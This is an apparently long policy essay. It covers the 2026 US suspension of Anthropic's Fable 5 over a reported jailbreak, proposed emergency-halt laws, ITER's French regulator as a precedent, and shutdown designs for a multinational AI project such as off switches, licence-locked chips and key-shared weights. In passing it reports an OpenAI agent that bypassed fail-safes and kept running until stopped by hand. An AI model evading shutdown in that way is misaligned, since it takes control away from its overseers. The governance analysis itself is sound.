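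The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, and about 24 hours of hurried discussion followed, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

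The government offered little evidence with the letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But he didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws.

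Anthropic later tested the technique itself and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model the company tested could do that too. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in these results because it wanted to sell Fable 5 again. The company also trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter refused more harmless requests as well. Lutnick let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

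Anthropic negotiated with the department, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, asked a federal judge on 23 June to cancel the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It had a serious legal argument. Users of Fable 5 receive its answers but never the model itself, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether this counts as an export. The department could reply that a rival can partly copy a model by training another one on its answers. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of capability they exist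 to govern.

The controls ended a week after Legion sued, so a court would have had to rule within days to make much difference. Such controls can stop the use of a model in an evening if the company obeys. They don't stop training, so Anthropic remained free to work on its next model.

### Telling safety from other motives

David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had mocked the idea of an AI licensing agency, defended the order. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyberweapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the export order as a last resort when Anthropic refused. If this account is right, the government did roughly what a careful regulator would do with a credible warning.

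The critics include more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, who asked the government to lift the restrictions. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable capabilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had blacklisted Anthropic in February, publicly celebrated the order. According to iTnews, a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. New evidence can justify withdrawing an approval after three days, but if there was any, it would help to know what it was.

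Some facts suggest that the order was not simply the result of a grudge against Anthropic. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes this release without naming the company, and Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House official, identifies the model. The Commerce Department also lifted its controls once Anthropic had a new filter. Officials may well have been worried about cyberattacks and also glad to see Anthropic suffer.

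Even honest assessors could have disagreed about the risk of Fable 5, because they could have measured it against different baselines. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak added nothing to what attackers could already do with other models. An official might instead have asked how much damage attackers could do with Fable 5, whatever else was available. The Frontier Model Forum describes this choice of baseline, but nobody had settled it beforehand. Anthropic is now drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of the scale's four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, which would build in Anthropic's preferred baseline.

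The government had published no standard of its own. An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to develop benchmarks for deciding which models needed attention, but Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) describes this work as almost certainly unfinished when the letter went out ten days later. The former official considers the safety concern legitimate, but says that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. He expected the government to refuse every request for a general release until somebody wrote a standard. He was too pessimistic about Fable 5, which returned within weeks, but without a standard a developer still can't know when it has done enough.

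Control over the restart also gave the government bargaining power. When Anthropic announced the end of the restrictions, it promised officials early access to new models, its own staff to work alongside government testers, and significant computing power. These were sensible offers, and Anthropic says they built on nearly two years of cooperation. But a company waiting for permission to sell its main product can't easily refuse requests, and outsiders can't tell which of these promises it would have made anyway. In a joint project, a government that could block the restart of a training run might ask for a datacentre in return for its approval.

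### A judge before the stop or after it

Days before the order, Amodei had proposed an agency with the power to block dangerous releases. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would make that power much harder to use. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

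Under the draft, registered evaluators would examine developers and their models periodically. The developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency or official could suspend its development, deployment or internal use.

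If this bill had been law in June, the department probably couldn't have stopped Fable 5. A handful of minor software flaws falls far short of an imminent billion-dollar disaster, and Lutnick would have had to show a judge his evidence. People who think the June order was arbitrary will like this. But the bill would also have delayed action against a dangerous model while evaluators, officials and a judge reviewed the case. The word "imminent" is a particular problem because a model that doubled the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack might be far too dangerous to release, even if no attack was about to happen.

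Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model. He considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would let the government halt dangerous deployments. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also thinks it is weaker, but he calls it "pretty reasonable" and says other frontier developers have done less. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected.

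UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that California's advisers would let state officials order an immediate halt without first going to court. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The developer could then ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and withdraw the order once the danger passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened.

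Rasser proposes something in between, with a new federal agency that would have fixed terms for its leaders and protected funding.

| Arrangement | Who orders the stop | What they must show | What happens during review |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | The Commerce Secretary | No published standard | The model stays restricted until the secretary lifts the order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the bill's thresholds | The model stays available until the judge decides |
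| California's proposal | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | The model stays off unless a court intervenes |
| Rasser's proposal | A new agency, after a review lasting 72 hours | A credible, acute threat | A temporary order applies, and lapses without written findings within 30 days |

California's design is better suited to a fast-moving danger, because a mistaken halt lasts only until a court corrects it. People could still doubt the state government's motives. The news site CalMatters notes that many people expect the governor, Gavin Newsom, to run for president, and he announced the plan in Washington with an attack on Trump's AI policy. The office that would investigate each shutdown also belongs to the state government that would have ordered it. The proposal has no legal force unless California's legislators adopt it,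 and a federal law like Anthropic's draft would override some of the state's existing AI rules.

The advisers also want developers to prove that they can shut their models down. This may be necessary, since Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that bypassed several fail-safes and kept running until somebody intervened by hand. The advisers would let the state cap the use of AI to design its successors, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). That cap would apply during development, where many of the dangers in a joint project would arise, whereas the main power in Anthropic's draft covers a model's release and use.

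### What a joint project would need

In June, people could at least ask whether the government treated other companies' models the same way. A joint project would have only one developer, so if a member government demanded a halt, the other members would have no similar case to compare it with and would have to judge its motives from the reasons it gave.

Published reasons could make it much easier for observers to judge why a government ordered a halt. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be worried about safety or to have another motive, such as winning a better share of the project's contracts. If a worried government would issue an unexplained order 60 percent of the time, and a government with another motive 80 percent of the time, an order lowers the observer's estimate that safety is the motive from 50 percent to 43 percent. Now suppose a halt can last beyond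 the first few days only if the safety board finds that the evidence meets a published standard. If a worried government would issue an order that met the standard 50 percent of the time, and a government with another motive only 10 percent of the time, such an order would raise the estimate from 50 percent to 83 percent. These figures are invented. The drawback of the standard is that a government that was rightly worried would sometimes fail to meet it.

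Some evidence would have to stay secret. Lutnick could hardly have published instructions for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but he could have said which tasks the jailbreak made possible and whether the government had reproduced it. In a joint project, board members with security clearance could read the secret evidence and publish their conclusion. They would also need to say which baseline they used.

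Having to publish reasons won't be enough to restrain governments that want to approve a run. For years, EU ministers set fishing quotas above the scientific advice, even though both figures were public. They came closer to the advice as the law set a standard and a deadline, and the governments that manage tuna fishing went further by adopting a formula for catch limits. This supports a treaty that bars a joint project's council from approving a run above the agreed risk limit unless the council meets the requirements for an override.

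A time limit is more difficult. Under Rasser's proposal, the government has the burden of proof and its orders lapse if it misses a deadline. This suits a commercial product that millions of people already use. With a training run, an automatic lapse could let a dangerous run restart because the reviewers needed six weeks instead of four. The treaty could instead keep the run stopped after the deadline but require the safety board to vote within another 14 days and publish the result. A government acting in bad faith could then delay a safe run by about six weeks, roughly the delay Anthropic later chose for itself.

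The treaty could also allow milder measures than a complete halt. The June order was meant to keep two models from foreigners, but it also cut off Americans, and the eventual remedy was a filter. A board that could pause one risky use of a model, or require closer monitoring while training continued, would have less reason to hesitate than one that could only order a complete halt or do nothing.

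Someone other than the government that demanded the halt would need to review it quickly. The safety board could judge the technical evidence, but the host's intelligence services might hold much of it and might also be asking for the halt. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, similarly objects that vetting wouldn't be independent under an American plan for intelligence officials to vet models with advice from the industry. Other members' intelligence services could check the host's claim against their own information. If the host alone had seen the evidence and refused to share it with the board's cleared members, the treaty could treat the halt as unproven and end it after the first few days.

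## Whether a stop can be enforced against the host country

A host country needs no evidence to continue a training run, because it can simply leave the machines on. Suppose the safety board refuses the run with ten times the computing power, and the host's ministers tell the datacentre's operators to start it anyway. The board can only repeat its refusal in writing, but the host's police can arrest operators who disobey the ministers.

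A minority of member states would be in the same position. Four of the nine governments might have a clear treaty right to block the run, but they have no police in the datacentre either. The host could also claim to have stopped the run, so the others would need a way to check.

The closest precedent is ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France. An expert body in the host country refused to let the project go ahead.

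### The French regulator and ITER

International organisations are normally immune from their host's laws. ITER is an exception because its founding agreement requires it to obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing, as Grammatico-Vidal explains in *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation*. Other fusion machines, such as JET in Britain, came under ordinary industrial law instead.

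France's nuclear regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), set hold points for ITER's construction. In February 2021 ITER asked permission to begin assembling the tokamak, the ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to confine extremely hot gas. ASN refused on 25 January 2022 in its letter *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022).

Several of ASN's objections concerned the weight on the concrete slab, 120 metres long and 80 metres wide, that supports the reactor. ITER hadn't finished designing the radiation shielding, and heavier shielding would increase the load. ITER's model of the building also left out recent design changes and existing faults, such as places where the slab had come away from its earthquake bearings.

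ASN also objected that ITER planned for the reactor to produce more neutrons over its life than the design allowed for, and hadn't properly accounted for how they would gradually make the surrounding materials radioactive. The first two sections of the steel vessel had the wrong dimensions, so ASN couldn't be sure that the planned welding would work. It told ITER not to do any work on those sections that would be hard to reverse, and suggested a thorough design review with outside experts before ITER applied again.

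ITER described the letter more mildly. In *Tokamak assembly hold point*, Perrier (2022), the head of ITER's safety department, wrote that ASN had requested "some further clarifications" and that the schedule hadn't been affected so far. He said the hold point covered welding the first two sections together, which ITER considered irreversible. In May 2022 ITER lowered the first section into the reactor pit.

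ITER then had to take the section out again. According to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*, corrosion had cracked the cooling pipes on the thermal shields, and ITER couldn't repair the shields without disassembling the module. ITER spent about three years repairing the shields and the edges of the vessel sections. It also reorganised its safety staff and drew up a new plan that changed parts of the design.

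The regulator, ASN, probably caused only a little of ITER's long delay, because the pandemic and the manufacturing defects would have delayed the project even if ASN had approved everything. In 2022 ITER was still officially aiming for first plasma in 2025 and full fusion experiments, with deuterium and tritium fuel, in 2035, according to Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER's fresh delays* (2022). It now expects to start operating in 2034 and to use that fuel in 2039, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*.

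ASN's successor, ASNR, reported that at the end of 2025 ITER still needed permission to assemble the vessel and planned to apply in 2026. ITER has struggled to produce a conclusive safety case for the reactor's whole life, so it proposes to make the case in stages, using what it learns in each stage to support the next. An AI project would probably ask for something similar.

In April 2026, the regulator also exempted the vessel from the rules for nuclear pressure equipment, because magnetic forces matter much more to its design than pressure does (ASNR, *Décision nº 2026-DC-042*). In return, ITER must have an approved outside body check the welding. It must also list the vessel's safety requirements within 12 months and include them in its answers on the hold point.

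Meanwhile, ITER installed the sixth of nine modules in the pit in July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Each module makes it more expensive for the regulator to refuse the welding. In the same way, an AI project could build the datacentre, collect the data and test the code before its board voted on the training run, and then point out how much a refusal would waste.

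### Why the refusal held

French judges didn't enforce the refusal. The 2007 agreement between the French government and the ITER Organization, *Accord entre le Gouvernement de la République française et l'Organisation internationale ITER*, gives the project immunity from French courts, but the project must still obey nuclear safety law. Either side can take an unresolved dispute about the agreement to arbitration. ITER can also challenge ASNR's decisions before France's highest administrative court.

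The immunity could normally be lifted only if ITER's Council, where the members vote, found that this wasn't against the members' interests. So if the director had, with the members' support, ignored the French nuclear safety regulator, ASN, a French judge could probably have done little.

ASN's refusal seems to have held for other reasons. ASN had its own experts and didn't work for the project. The members had promised to obey French safety law years before they knew what obeying it would involve. ASN also didn't have to prove that the reactor was dangerous, because assembly couldn't begin without its approval. ITER will need the regulator's permission again before it can operate, so defying it over the welding would have been foolish.

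A training run might lack this last protection. A reactor is worth very little without permission to run it, but a model is usable as soon as training ends, and a host that had ignored a block on training could also ignore a block on deployment.

ITER also had little reason to resist, since it couldn't have welded the misshapen sections safely anyway. The case shows that governments will place a joint project under an outside regulator and accept an unwelcome decision from it. It is still unknown how they would respond if a refusal denied them something they badly wanted.

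ITER's inspection rules would need changing for AI. The French government and ITER Organization initially agreed on five to ten nuclear safety inspections a year, plus any that followed the discovery of a problem. ASNR carried out five in 2025, according to ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026). Five a year may be enough for a building site, but an AI training run could start and finish between two visits, so a board would need staff on site all the time.

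CERN has two host countries because its site crosses the border between France and Switzerland. The *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2010), a single agreement between both governments and CERN, covers radiation protection and the safety of CERN's installations. A joint AI project with datacentres in two countries could also involve both governments in its safety rules. Its treaty would have to settle what happens if one host's regulator approves a training run and the other's refuses it.

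### If France had wanted to go ahead

ASN was part of the French state. If France had been determined to start welding and the other members had thought it too dangerous, the duty to obey French safety law would not have protected them, because France could have changed the law or put pressure on the regulator. France would have been in the same position as a host that can dismiss uncooperative experts.

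ITER's immunities are meant to protect its members from a host that interferes with the project. French officials usually need the director's consent to enter the buildings, and France may not requisition or confiscate the project's property. Grammatico-Vidal cites a United Nations legal memorandum warning that without such immunities a host would dominate the other members. But the immunities are only promises, and an arbitrator might take longer to rule on a breach than a project takes to train a model.

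The members also have a less formal protection, because they supply much of the reactor as finished parts. South Korea made four of the nine vessel sections and Europe made five. If France had seized the site in 2022, it would have needed the other members to finish a half-built reactor. This protection weakens as the parts arrive, and the last vessel section reached the site in autumn 2026.

Chips could play the same role in an AI project if the members delivered them in batches and stopped deliveries if the host broke the rules. Forethought suggests allies could threaten to withhold advanced chips and the machines that make them. Withholding them would hurt a host that planned to build several more models. It would do much less to stop a training run on chips already in the datacentre, and the host might think the next model was the only one that mattered.

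### Spreading the computers

Forethought proposes placing half of the project's computers in the United States and spreading the rest over the other founding members. Suppose a training run takes 100 days on all of them, and its speed depends only on how many are working. If the United States seized its half, the run would take 200 days. The other members would have more than three extra months to negotiate, but the run wouldn't stop.

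Each of the other eight founders would have little influence. If they shared the remaining half of the computers equally, one founder could lengthen the run to only about 107 days by switching off its share. Forethought's draft treaty doesn't require them to split that half. It puts it on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries", so Canada, for example, could host all of it. Only the United States and Canada could then physically switch anything off.

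Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that developers typically concentrate chips for training in large datacentres because the chips need to communicate constantly. If the project ran each training run at a single site to save time, and the largest site was in the United States, having computers in other countries would not restrain the United States. Spreading computers across countries helps even less with deployment, because using a finished model can take far fewer chips than training it.

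### Off switches

Forethought would also give the leaders of every founding country access to off switches, in case the United States took over the datacentres. Forethought's voting rules let the United States approve a training run alone, but if a founder such as New Zealand could use a switch by itself, it could stop any run. American negotiators would surely notice that this gave each founder a veto that the United States had refused them in the voting rules.

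Requiring two or three founders to act together would be a reasonable compromise. As an invented example, suppose each of the nine founders independently wants to stop 10 percent of safe runs and recognises 50 percent of dangerous ones.

| Founders needed to stop a run | Safe run stopped | Dangerous run stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 23% | 98% |
| 3 | 5% | 91% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 75% |

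Requiring two founders rather than one to block a run would allow many more safe runs to proceed and let through few additional dangerous ones. If the founders tended to miss the same dangers, they would stop fewer of the dangerous runs.

A more basic weakness of an ordinary off switch is that it works only if the stop signal arrives. The host could cut the cable and leave the machines running. Machines that stopped whenever they didn't receive a signal would be safer. Sastry and colleagues describe a chip with a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically. If the licence expires, the chip stops working or slows down. If the founders had to renew the licences every week, a host that broke with them on day 40 of a run would have at most seven days before it had to defeat the locks.

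The host country might well defeat remote shutdown mechanisms, since it would have the chips, good engineers and plenty of time. But it would have to do so deliberately, and the other members would probably find out if they had staff on site. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even a misaligned AI system, could use a remote shutdown mechanism to disable or manipulate the computers. If nine governments had access to the mechanism, an attacker could try to get in through any of them.

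### Dividing the weights

Forethought's third safeguard is to encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, if this is technically feasible, so that at least two thirds of the founders must agree to unlock them. With nine founders, unlocking the model would take six, so any four could prevent it by refusing.

One way to do this is to divide the key instead of the weights. The project chooses a secret key *k* and five random numbers, and uses them to write a formula:

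*f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

The first founder receives *f*(1), the second receives *f*(2), and so on up to *f*(9). Any six of these values are enough to work out the whole formula, and therefore *k*. If the project does the arithmetic using only remainders after division by a large prime number, five values give no information about *k*, because every possible key fits them equally well.

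Dividing the model weights among the founders would give the smaller ones some protection. Even if the voting clause in Forethought's draft treaty let the United States deploy a model alone, the United States would still need five other founders to unlock the weights. But the draft treaty doesn't mention divided weights or off switches, so the smaller founders would have to negotiate for both.

The United States might object that the other founders could also unlock a model without it. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 exclude the United States. The project could prevent this by always requiring the American share, which would give the United States the same veto over unlocking that it already has over deployment.

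Dividing the weights doesn't stop a training run in progress, because the machines have to read and change the weights continuously. It also doesn't stop a model already in use, and a host with an unencrypted copy could ignore the key. A host without a copy could retrain the model, since it would still have its half of the computers and probably many of the engineers.

Combining divided weights with an off switch works better. Suppose any two of the nine founders can switch the machines off, the shutdown clears every unencrypted copy of the weights, and restarting takes six of the nine key shares. Two worried governments could then stop a run within minutes, but to keep it stopped they would need two more governments to withhold their shares. If the other seven thought the alarm was false, they could restart the run the same day.

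### Shared control of the start

Sastry and colleagues propose that chips begin a large computation only after all the required parties have signed it cryptographically. These parties could be regulators, independent auditors or an international body, and they could also have digital votes and vetoes over how much computing power a run may use.

They compare this to permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation from several people. The United States first put them on weapons it kept in allied countries, partly so that a host couldn't use them without American consent. That is close to the problem here, but a large difference is that the United States had its own soldiers guarding many of those weapons, whereas the other members of an AI project would have none at the host's datacentre.

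Sastry and colleagues call their idea speculative and think only extreme risks might justify it. They warn it could give each veto holder enormous power. Letting many groups block decisions that affect them has often obstructed good projects, including ones that would have served the groups' own aims.

The people who sign also need to know enough about a run to judge whether it is dangerous. Its size alone isn't enough, but a full description could help a spy. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into "zero-knowledge" proofs, which let one party prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. The engineers might prove, for example, that a run stays below an agreed size without disclosing their code. Such a proof couldn't show whether the model was likely to deceive its testers, so the governments would still need someone they trusted to read the safety case.

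### Could the safety board hold a key?

A safety board would be a natural key holder, since Sastry and colleagues include independent auditors among the possible holders. The board's key could be divided among its five members so that four of them had to combine their shares to use it. The machines would then enforce the four-vote rule directly, and a host that wanted to ignore a refusal would have to break the locks instead of just instructing the operators.

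The board's key would matter most when few governments agreed with the board. Four founders who oppose a run can block it without the board by withholding their own shares. In the example, only three governments oppose the run that uses ten times the computing power, so the six in favour could start it unless the board's key was also required.

The project could still allow an override. A run might start with either the board's key and six founders' shares, or seven founders' shares without the board's key. If a seventh government were persuaded, the run could go ahead without anyone taking the board's key by force, which would remove one reason to threaten the board's members.

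Members of an independent safety board would need protection from the host country. The agreement between France and the ITER Organization gives the representatives of ITER's members immunity from arrest while on official business. It gives ITER's experts less protection. Their official papers are inviolable and they can't be sued or prosecuted for what they do as experts, but they can be arrested. An AI treaty would have to protect board members at least as well as the ITER agreement protects members' representatives.

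The treaty would also have to specify what happens to a board member's share of the key when that member leaves. If successors inherited shares automatically, governments could get a working key the same day by replacing two sceptics with supporters. The treaty could instead freeze a dismissed member's share until a court had upheld the dismissal. Like the fixed four-vote rule, this would give governments less reason to dismiss a sceptic.

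The board's legal immunities wouldn't stop a host country that had decided to break the treaty. The governments that opposed the training run would have the strongest reason to shelter the board, and could do so most easily on their own territory. A board member who worked beside the datacentre could keep her share of the key in a vault in New Zealand, where the host's police couldn't seize it even if they detained her.
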